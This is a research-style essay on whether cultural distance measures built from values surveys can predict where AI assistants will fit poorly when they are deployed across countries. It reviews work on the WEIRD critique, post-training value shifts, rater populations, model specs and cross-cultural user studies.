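# Predicting value misfit when AI systems are deployed across different societies

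## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that build AI assistants often release them in dozens of countries at once. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a launch in 41 European countries, with chat in six languages. Later that year, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) described the expansion of Google's AI search to over 40 new countries and territories and more than 35 new languages.

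Suppose a developer is about to launch an assistant in forty countries but can test it closely in only five. Close testing is slow because local people have to use the assistant for real purposes, and someone who knows the place has to read its answers about a marriage, a debt, a dying parent or a quarrel with a boss. The developer wants to know before the launch which five countries to pick.

One proposal is to choose test countries by how far their values are from those of the model's reference population, the people whose text, ratings and written rules shaped its values. Social scientists have surveyed people's values in many countries for decades, and some have reduced the answers to a distance index, a single number for how far apart two societies are. The developer could use this index to find which five of the forty countries are furthest from the reference population and test the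 model there, in the hope that these are where value misfit will be worst. Value misfit is behaviour that fails people in a target society (one where the model is in use) because it rests on values or norms that do not suit them.

### How a model comes to have default values

An assistant of this kind runs on a language model. ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* explains that developers train such models on vast pools of data to predict the most plausible next word in a sentence. Nobody writes values into the model during this first stage, called pretraining, but the text is full of them. If most of the advice columns in the training data treat a daughter's moving out at eighteen as normal, similar advice becomes the plausible continuation when a worried mother asks about it.

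Pretraining is followed by post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining models for specific tasks once the main training is over. In much of this work, people or other AI models compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. When the raters are human, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also write rules. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, these rules make up a public document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". So at least three groups influence a model, and they may live in different places and disagree with one another: the people who wrote the text it was trained on, the raters, and the people who wrote the rules.

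A model's default behaviour is what it does when the user gives no country, culture or role. Defaults matter because many users will never change them. OpenAI has written that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and it collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide to help revise its rules. Some defaults are also deliberately uniform across countries. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to a rule for its own consumer products. Except where the law requires it, localization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, which contains the most easily adjusted rules.

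Researchers use the word "aligned" in two ways. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, distinguish alignment with human preferences, as in post-training, from agreement between a model's answers and the values of a group. Raters can find a model helpful and polite even when its answers match a given country's values rather badly. Only agreement with a named population helps the developer with forty countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) defines "cultural value alignment" as aligning models with the values of specific cultural communities.

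### The WEIRD critique

The worry that something built on one population will fail in others predates language models and came to AI research from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) pointed out that psychologists had been making claims about "humans" from a very narrow sample. In the top journals of six subfields between 2003 and 2007, 96% of the samples came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population. The United States alone supplied 68% of the subjects, many of them psychology undergraduates. Henrich and his colleagues called these populations WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

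Henrich and colleagues argued that WEIRD subjects are a poor basis for generalizing about people, because populations differ and WEIRD subjects are often at the far end of the distribution. They compared industrialized with small-scale societies, then Western with other industrialized societies, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans. In every comparison, they found effects that changed in size, and some that vanished or reversed. For example, in the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give another, first-year American undergraduates gave away 32% on average, while adults in Missouri gave 47%.

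The critique has mostly held up. Jia (2026), in *Global minds and local contexts*, reports that a later count in the same journals put the American share at 67%, almost unchanged. But one of the critique's prominent examples is now in dispute. Henrich and colleagues used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, as evidence that even basic perception varies with culture. Jia describes recent work that finds inconsistencies in the old cross-cultural data and supports more universal mechanisms of perception.

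The original WEIRD paper does not support choosing the least WEIRD countries as the places to test an AI system. It left personal values out of its review on the ground that everyone already expected them to vary. It also warned that its comparisons did not place societies along a single continuum, and it said that researchers did not yet have a principled way to predict which findings would carry over. Henrich (2024) repeats the warning in *WEIRD*. He compares sorting the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins. Non-penguins include cobras, robins, ticks and octopuses, and two societies that are both very different from the United States can likewise have very little in common.

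The distance scale came ten years later, in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (2020). Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues used the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in representative national samples, to compute a cultural distance between any two of 80 countries. They offered the scale as a guide for researchers deciding where to collect data next. Developers deciding where to test a product face nearly the same problem.

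Psychologists have since tested whether culture explains where findings fail. Many Labs 2 reran 28 studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries, and a crude split into WEIRD and less WEIRD countries made a significant difference to only three of them. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reanalysed the data with better measures of culture. They found slightly larger effects of culture, but the overall conclusion barely changed. Their simulations indicated that the project had little power to detect cultural differences, because its participants came overwhelmingly from universities and an online work platform, 39% of them in the United States. The null result is therefore weak evidence about culture. A study can cover dozens of countries and still be a weak test of cultural distance if its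 participants are too alike.

### The argument in five premises

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applied the critique to language models under the slogan "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". It compared a GPT model's survey answers with those of people in 49 countries and found that the similarity tended to fall as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect falling line and 0 would be no linear relation. This result made cultural distance look promising as a way to predict misfit.

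To get from a number like that to a choice of test countries takes an argument, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. A model's default values resemble those of an identifiable reference population.
2. Surveys measure values comparably across societies.
3. A distance index built on those surveys captures the differences that matter for behaviour.
4. Value misfit grows with that distance.
5. The index adds something to simpler facts about a country, such as its wealth, its language or the volume of web text its people have produced.

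Therefore a developer can use distance to rank societies by risk before deployment.

A model can resemble a reference population only if its default answers are stable. If its answer flips when a tester rewords the question, it has no clear position to compare with the population's. The population must also be specific. "Adults in the United States" would do, but "the West" is too vague. The true match might be a group spread over many countries, such as graduates or people with high incomes, and Wightman and colleagues object for this sort of reason to the literature's habit of defining populations by borders. Or the model may match no human population because of its post-training. Atari and colleagues note that efforts to stop harmful output could make a model less like people anywhere, since natural human behaviour includes plenty of harmful speech.

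Survey answers are comparable across countries only if the question measures the same thing in the same way in each country, which survey researchers call measurement invariance. Suppose a survey asks whether most people can be trusted, and respondents in one country picture their neighbours while respondents in another picture strangers on a train. The two averages will differ partly because the respondents understood the question differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, raised a version of this problem against the WEIRD critique. They suggested that results in economic games may differ because people interpret the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology.

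Even a perfectly comparable survey might cover the wrong topics. An index averages over many questions, and for a developer that average has to track what comes up when people use an assistant. If the survey omits who in a family should hear a diagnosis first, and how bluntly, the index can be small for a country where the assistant gets this badly wrong. Averaging also hides which values differ. One country may be far from the United States mostly on religion and another mostly on attitudes to authority, yet both could have the same index.

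When people ask whether distance "works", most mean whether misfit grows with distance. Testing that claim requires a measure of misfit that does not come from the same survey as the index. If a model answered every survey question exactly as the average American does, its gap from each country's average answers would closely follow that country's distance from the United States, largely because both are calculated from the same answers. This would not show whether any user was badly served. The claim also assumes that users get the model's default behaviour. If the model adapts to the user's language or to a stated country, the remaining misfit could follow some other pattern.

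Finally, the index is worth using only if it improves on predictions made from simpler facts about countries. Differences in wealth, language and web text could all correlate with cultural distance, and a developer can look up national income in minutes. A fair test would predict misfit from the simple facts alone, then add the index and see whether the predictions improve for countries left out of the fitting. Coverage also matters, because the index of Muthukrishna and colleagues covered 80 countries, while Google's AI search reaches over 200 countries and territories, according to Budaraju.

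A forecast could succeed for a while even if one of the premises were false, for instance if distance predicted misfit only because it happened to correlate with national income. But the developer would lose the reason to expect the forecast to succeed again with the next model, which may have different training text, raters and rules.

### Three uses of a forecast

How much of this argument has to be true depends on what the developer wants from the forecast. Ranking countries requires the least, because it needs only a rough order. Suppose misfit itself, and not just dissimilarity of survey answers, had a correlation of 0.7 with distance, and both were normally distributed. The five most distant of the forty countries would then include, on average, two or three of the five with the worst misfit, while five countries drawn at random would include fewer than one. The developer would get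 this improvement from a table lookup, but would still miss about half of the worst cases.

Estimating the size of a failure is harder. A developer might want to know whether misfit in a given country will be a mild annoyance or a reason to delay the launch. A correlation can't show this because it has no units. The forecast would need a scale for misfit and a stable rule for converting cultural distance into a value on that scale. Muthukrishna and colleagues measure distance with the cultural fixation index, the share of all variation in survey answers that lies between two societies rather than within them. They caution that 0.6 does not represent twice the distance of 0.3, which complicates the conversion.

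A single distance per country also cannot show which behaviour will fail. This may be what the developer most needs to know, since a test team arriving in a country has to decide whether to spend its weeks on medical advice, jokes about religion or letters to officials. Separate distances for separate topics might help, and the same survey method can produce them from subsets of the questions, such as those on family or politics. Each distance would then need its own evidence that it correlates with misfit on that topic, which is much more to establish than a single correlation across countries.

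## Whose values a model learns

Atari and colleagues measured each country's cultural distance from the United States. Using the United States as the starting point makes sense only if the model's values are roughly American. Those values could have come from the people who wrote its training text, rated its responses or wrote its rules, but developers have published little about who these people are.

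### The authors of the text

Pretraining text comes largely from the open internet, but outsiders often can't inspect it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied nine models built on Meta's Llama 2 or on a model from the French company Mistral. Neither company had released its pretraining data, so outsiders couldn't count the writers by country, let alone by education.

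Researchers know more about the text used for supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, in which a developer trains the model to imitate example answers. Ryan and colleagues identified the languages in two open fine-tuning datasets. The one used for the chat model Tülu 2 was 86.9% English, followed by Spanish at 2.5% and French at 2.3%. It covered 51 languages, but only 71 of its more than a million examples were in Bengali. The other dataset, UltraChat, was 99.9% English.

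The language of a text is a poor guide to its country of origin, though. Indians and Nigerians write a great deal of English, and a Spanish text could come from Madrid or Lima. Some of the example answers were written by AI models. The popular Alpaca dataset is synthetic, and the answers in another, WildChat, came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A model trained on such data learns values indirectly from whoever shaped the earlier model.

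*Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, compared a GPT-3.5 model's answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The model matched rich and Western countries better. With no count of who wrote the training text, the study used internet statistics as a stand-in. The number of internet users in a country had no significant correlation with the match, which fits poorly with the idea that a model simply absorbs the values of whoever is online. A score for internet freedom, which covers access, censorship and users' rights, accounted for part of the advantage of rich and Western countries, but most of it remained. Qi and colleagues add that internet freedom might also reflect where developers recruit the people who rate the model's answers, so this result does not establish that the training text is responsible.

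### The people who rate the answers

The best-documented raters worked on InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. Ryan and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI reported its raters' demographics, but by 2024 most of the teams that later built preference datasets from human ratings had not.

Developers make many choices that affect whose values a model learns, and users never see them. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list the raters' backgrounds and expertise, the platform that recruits them, their pay, the guidelines they follow, and how disagreements are settled. The guidelines may matter more than the raters' nationalities. Some developers ask raters for their own opinion of an answer, while others ask them to judge it against a narrow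 set of principles. A rater in Manila who faithfully applies an American company's principles will pass on fewer Filipino values than one who gives their own opinion.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when most raters come from WEIRD populations, their ratings favour one set of cultural assumptions. This is plausible, but the feedback does not always come from human raters. GPT-4 provided it for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined most closely.

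One of these three, Starling, shows that opinions in the ratings don't always reach the assistant. Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers during its training. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries filled in as the answer. Its ranking of countries was very close to that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.93), even though the ratings came from GPT-4, not from Americans. But the assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries quite differently, and much like other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues' explanation is that if questions like these never come up in preference training, the scores can't change the model's answers, so it keeps its opinions from pretraining.

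### How post-training moves values

On topics that post-training does cover, it can move a model's answers far from the views in its pretraining text. Ryan and colleagues took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and compared each country's spread of answers with the probabilities a model gave to the same options. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 0.3 percentage points more similar to Americans' than to Jordanians', and afterwards the gap was 4.5 points. The same gap between Americans and Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The model started 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but ended 3.5 points closer to Americans. The comparisons with Germany and Australia hardly changed.

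All the base models in this test started out closer to Nigerians than to Americans, which "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" would not predict for models trained on mostly English internet text. This may be an artefact, because a base model often spreads its probability over many options, and that spread will resemble the answers of whichever country's respondents were most divided.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, later tracked the change as it happened. They saved copies of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning quickly produced most of the change in the answers. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of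 it in the first tenth of the training. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca instead, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so any views on immigration it learns from them are unintended.

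Preference training came next and changed the model's values little. Bhatia and colleagues attributed this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in two standard datasets differed mostly in style and length, and seldom in values. When they built pairs that did differ in values, one training algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53, while another left it almost unchanged. So raters can shift a model's values, but only if the answers they compare differ in values and the algorithm allows the shift. In ordinary post-training, the writers of the example answers seem a better candidate for the reference population than the raters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat.

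These models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained on public data, while commercial developers use far more data, most of it secret. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the pattern may hold for larger systems.

Post-training also makes a model's answers more uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer survey questions in the role of particular respondents from 12 countries, and divided the standard deviation of their answers by that of the real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. After supervised fine-tuning the ratio was 0.59, and later stages left it between 0.60 and 0.64. A version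 that Ziaei trained further on survey answers was the most accurate model in the study, but its answers had only 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, against 70% to 87% for the WEIRD countries. These are role-played answers, not defaults, but they affect what it means for a model to "resemble" a society, because a model that gives the same answer for nearly every Nigerian could match the Nigerian average and still be unlike most Nigerians.

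Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of models on cases where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Llama moved furthest towards the personal preference and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. The shift seems more consistent in politics. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites work by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions were close to neutral, although a base model that answered almost at random would also look neutral.

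### Rules written by a few people

Far fewer people write a model's rules than wrote the text it learns from. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of its rules built on five values. Models should serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Application developers and users then direct the models within those boundaries. In March, OpenAI had said it did not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few".

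Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that context alone can override the weaker guidelines. But top-level instructions come only from the Spec itself, so a user in Jakarta cannot change them.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its equivalent in January 2026. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors", but gives no countries for any of them. Outside experts helped in areas where AI models pose higher risks, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The constitution is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*).

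A model may not share the values of the people who write its rules, because they can tell it to defer to other people's values. OpenAI's October revision added a default on following relevant social norms. If training on this default succeeds, the model should resemble OpenAI's staff less and each user's society more. But the model first has to work out which norms are relevant. When someone asks in English how to turn down a cousin's wedding invitation, the model may have little evidence of which society's norms apply, and it is likely to fall back on the norms in its training text and example answers.

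OpenAI and Anthropic also write different kinds of rules for their models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to form a character. A description of good character probably leaves more for the model to fill in from its training text, though this is a guess. Testing it would require training the same base model twice with different written rules and comparing the results, which outsiders can't do with the leading commercial models.

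### Models and their home countries

If the staff and raters near a developer's headquarters set a model's values, Chinese models should resemble China and French models should resemble France. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared eight models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They used a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who described national cultures by their scores on a few dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Each model took the survey 50 times with no country specified. Luther and Brown calculated each model's scores on six dimensions and, for each country, added up the absolute differences between the model's scores and the country's.

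| Model | Developer's country | Closest of the six countries | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | United States | 52 |
| GPT-5 | United States | United States | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | United States | 114 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-4 | United States | Iran | 89 |
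| Mistral Large | France | None within 120 | Over 200 on average |

A model's home country would have correctly predicted which country's values it was closest to for three of the five American models, but for neither of the Chinese models. The model closest to the United States was Chinese. The DeepSeek models were the furthest from China, differing from it by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

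This is fairly strong evidence against using a developer's home country as the reference population, but weaker evidence for using the United States. It was the only English-speaking country of the six, so the same models might have been even closer to Canada or Australia. Luther and Brown conclude that the results reflect biases in the training data, but they had no training data to check this against. Training data also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 was closest to Iran and GPT-4.1 to the United States, since both models came from the same company and presumably learned from similar text.

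Some of the scatter may come from the survey's arithmetic. The formula for individualism, for example, multiplies differences between average answers by 35, so a change of 0.4 in the average answer to one question moves the score by 14 points. Llama's distances from Iran and France differ by the same amount. Each formula also includes a constant, which Luther and Brown set so that the midpoint of each dimension was 50. A different constant would shift all eight models together along that dimension and could change which country was nearest.

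A second comparison, using a different survey, also found that a model's origin made little difference. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to 12 models, most of them small, of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. They used the answers to place the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart of countries with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. But models from the same developer could differ widely on the secular axis. Two small versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.8 and 4.0, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored −0.6.

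### A profile that matches no population

Those two small Qwen models were too secular to fit on a chart of 88 countries. Mistral Large was far from all six countries in Luther and Brown's test, and Atari and colleagues had already found their 2023 model to be an outlier among human samples. Results like these fit the rival view that models have idiosyncratic patterns of answers that match no human group. Qi and colleagues attribute this view to Boelaert and colleagues (2024).

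Qi and colleagues found that their model's fit varied systematically with wealth. This is consistent with a model being far from everyone's values, since it can still be closer to Canadians' values than to Pakistanis'.

For a developer who wants to rank countries, the direction in which the model departs from the United States matters more than how far it departs. Treat each set of values as a point, with U for the United States, M for the model and C for a target society. Then the squared distance from the model to the society is

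$$|C-M|^2 = |C-U|^2 - 2\,(M-U)\cdot(C-U) + |M-U|^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared distance from the United States, which is what the developer would look up. The last term is the same for every country, so it can't change their order. The middle term can change the order because it brings a society closer to the model if both differ from the United States in the same direction, and moves it further away if they differ in opposite directions.

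Suppose the model differs from the United States in a way that no country does, for instance by giving bland middle answers to questions that divide every population. The middle term is then about zero. Distance from the United States still ranks the countries correctly, although it underestimates how badly the model fits all of them, including the United States. Now suppose the model is 4 units more secular than Americans. A society 3 units more secular than the United States is only 1 unit from the model, while a society 2 units more traditional is 6 units away. The secular society is farther from the United States, so it looks riskier, and the developer would send its testers there instead of to the traditional society.

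A developer could instead give the survey to the model and measure distance from the model's own answers. This would remove the need to identify a reference population, at least for ranking, but the developer would have to repeat the exercise for every new model, and the model's answers would have to be stable. Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much each model's answer to a question varied with the random seed and with the wording of the prompt, then divided this by how much the models' average answers differed from one another. In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common answer in only four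 of 29 variants of the prompt.

A developer could average a model's answers over many wordings to get a steadier position, but steadiness doesn't make a model more like any human population. The model whose position changed least with tone, by at most 0.11 units, was one of the two Qwen models that fell beyond the top edge of the chart.

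## What counts as value misfit and how it is measured

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how two groups of users can want different replies. Some would like the reply to affirm their faith, and others would like a secular one about how healing takes time. If an assistant always gives the secular reply, and that reply is well written and has no factual mistakes, it still fails the religious users, and the failure is purely one of value misfit.

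Behaviour counts as value misfit only if it serves somebody worse and values are the cause. A difference in values is not enough by itself. For example, a model's survey answers may give religion less weight than most Nigerians do, but this does no harm to a Nigerian who wants help with a spreadsheet.

One can check whether a failure comes from a model's values by asking whether the same model would still fail with perfect knowledge and perfect grammar. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports two failures that don't count as value misfit by this test. A South African teacher wrote to ChatGPT in Sepedi and sometimes got answers in Sesotho, a related language. A teacher in Taiwan was preparing material on two Indigenous dishes of raw meat marinated with millet, and ChatGPT could not tell them apart. More training text might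 fix these failures of language skill and factual knowledge, but it might not fix an assistant that tells every unhappy employee to confront the boss.

Sometimes the check gives no clear result. An assistant that advises a 25-year-old in Lagos to move out of the family home may be misjudging rents there, treating living alone as a mark of adulthood, or doing both.

### Hard cases

Value misfit occurs when a model fails a particular person on a particular request, so any figure for a whole country is a summary over many people and requests. For example, a gay man in a country where most people tell survey researchers that homosexuality is never justifiable might ask an assistant how to come out to his sister. A model more tolerant than his neighbours may serve him very well, in which case there is no misfit, even though its tolerance would increase its measured distance from his society in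 a survey comparison. The same model might fail a conservative father by lecturing him when he asks how to talk to his son.

A model can also suit the majority while leaving minorities worse off. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a simulation with the American participants, they let random groups of 100 people pick one model for the whole population. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the population tended to be higher than when the group was representative, but non-white participants were worse off. A country average would show only the improvement. Even the most popular model came top only 45% of the time when Americans compared it with a few others, so no choice of model would have pleased most people.

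Some users want something unlike their own opinions. An atheist may need a eulogy for her Catholic grandmother, and a student may want the best case for a policy he hates. A model that matched the user's values would do worse at these tasks. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. Their average importance ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89.

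Even a user who wants an AI to reflect local values may mean either her own values or her community's. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* surveyed over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and those they thought their community held. The two profiles were similar but not the same. Someone asking how to behave at a future mother-in-law's table needs to know what the community expects, even if she finds it absurd, while someone deciding whether to marry into the family may need help with her own priorities. Misfit must therefore be judged against the person's purpose. Local values matter a great deal because they usually bear on that purpose, but agreeing with them is not the goal in itself.

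### Local values or a common floor

This leaves open what to do when serving one person's purpose would hurt another. Some people think models should follow local values as far as possible, and others want every model to respect the same minimum set of rights everywhere.

The case for local values is partly about legitimacy, since a company in California has no mandate to decide how families in Jakarta should treat their elders. It is also practical, because if an assistant encourages a woman to defy her father, she, not the developer, lives with the consequences. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* adds that individual preferences alone cannot determine the right action in social situations, because it also depends on relationships and shared expectations.

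The case for a floor starts with the fact that majorities can approve of cruelty. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, and in some countries a sizeable share of people have said yes. A model that matched those responses would sometimes produce answers that justify wife-beating. Kirk and colleagues similarly question how far human feedback is legitimate, because people can prefer things that are bad for themselves, perhaps because they lack information, or bad for others.

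Defenders of local values can reply that somebody has to set the minimum standards for every society, and a small number of people at a few companies now do it. OpenAI's rule that localization should not override its higher-level principles already works as one such standard, and most of the world had little say in it. People who agree on a right in the abstract also disagree about what it requires, such as whether free speech covers insults to a prophet.

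The two principles probably conflict on a small share of requests. Helping with a wedding toast or a quarrel about who pays for dinner doesn't require a theory of rights. It seems more reasonable to set a few minimum standards, on things like violence and coercion, and let the user's purpose and local norms decide the rest than to rely on either principle alone.

The dispute still affects measurement, because countries differ especially widely on questions that a floor of rights might cover, such as homosexuality and the position of women. Anyone who accepts a floor will regard some of the gap between a model and a distant society as the model behaving correctly, and will conclude that a survey comparison overstates misfit there. A developer who takes this view could therefore rank the same forty countries differently from one who rejects the floor and counts the whole gap, even if both use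 the same data.

### From questionnaires to situations

Researchers have measured misfit, or something close to it, in four ways. They compare a model's survey answers with a population's, ask local users to rate its replies, test its behaviour on realistic tasks, or record how much work users do before a reply is usable. Survey comparisons are the cheapest by far and cover the most countries. Nguyen and Ahmad compared their models with 88 countries, while the study of users' work described below covers three places and 30 people.

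Even for humans, survey answers are a poor guide to which values someone will put first in a real situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gave participants a standard 21-item values questionnaire, then had them rank the values that mattered in particular situations, such as a family conflict. Their questionnaire profiles predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method may explain some of this weakness, because a language model translated the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's categories, and any mistakes would pull the score towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outranked self-direction in questions of law and social justice, while self-direction outranked conformity by three to one in personal life choices.

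A model's questionnaire answers can also differ from how it writes, and people who use it to write emails care only about the phrasing. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of translation between English and Japanese, points out that a model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still phrase an email to a superior bluntly.

### Are distant users less satisfied?

Asking users avoids this problem. If misfit grows with cultural distance and users notice it, people in distant societies should like AI assistants less. The evidence so far doesn't show this, and some of it suggests the opposite.

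In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people react to chatbots that behave like companions, participants in four countries rated AI replies on scales that included likability and trust. Indians gave higher ratings than Americans and Britons, and Nigerians gave the highest. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The rating tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of 0.52), though with ten countries this could easily be chance. These ratings give no sign that users in culturally distant countries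 found the chatbot alien, but they don't measure whether it gave good advice, and the researchers steered the conversations away from sensitive topics, where values would probably matter most.

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) looks more favourable to the distance hypothesis. It surveyed people in seven Western countries about using AI for emotional support. The British and Americans scored highest on perceived benefits, use and trust, and continental Europeans scored lower, with the Dutch last. But a gap between English-speaking countries and the rest could come from the models working better in English as easily as from their values. There seems to be no proper comparison of satisfaction across cultures yet. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users evaluate chat assistants, lists such a comparison as future work.

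Models can get high ratings in Nigeria without fitting Nigerians well. People in some countries choose the top of any rating scale more often. Online studies attract people who already like technology, and in *CompanionSim* those who described themselves as expert with AI or quick to adopt new tools gave higher ratings. Users also judge an assistant against their alternatives, so free medical advice looks better when the nearest doctor is three hours away. People who found the assistant useless have probably stopped using it, so they won't be in a sample of users.

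Comparing one person's ratings of different replies removes much of this, because a generous rater is generous to every reply. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models this way, and the order changed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The models date from 2023, all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the rankings were noisy in samples of 100 people, so these particular shifts may mean little.

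It is also unclear whether values caused the differences in ratings. Ratings mostly measure how good a reply is. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* reanalyzed the conversations in which Kirk and colleagues had prompted people to raise values or controversies, and sorted the reasons participants gave for their preferences. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Participants did not cite values steadily more often as the two replies differed more in values.

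Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately making the replies differ in values. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or for help talking to one's mother. For most prompts, they picked one reply at each end of an axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map and one balanced reply, and added a default reply from a Llama model. Nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India then chose their favourites, with each person judging replies to 20 prompts.

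People within each of the five countries disagreed widely, and substantial numbers preferred each combination of traditional or secular and survival or self-expression values. These two axes are the main ones along which countries differ in the World Values Survey, but they did not account for significant variation between countries in preferences on everyday requests. Indians and the French, for example, differed little on them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found a weaker form of this pattern with a values questionnaire in four Asian societies, where the average gap between demographic groups within a society was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between societies.

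This is a problem for any forecast by country, because if most of the disagreement about what makes a good reply is within countries, the distance between countries can predict little of it. The result may not extend to weightier requests, though. People in Egypt and Sweden could well differ more over advice about a divorce, for example. The prompts in the study were mostly light, the translators left out a few that did not carry over to other cultures, and people judged replies to questions they hadn't asked.

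### Behaviour on realistic tasks

A tester can also examine how a model handles ordinary tasks, without involving users. Zhang and colleagues gave their prompts to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced one. Its judgments matched their own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models had average scores that were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human participants had preferences at least that secular and self-expressive.

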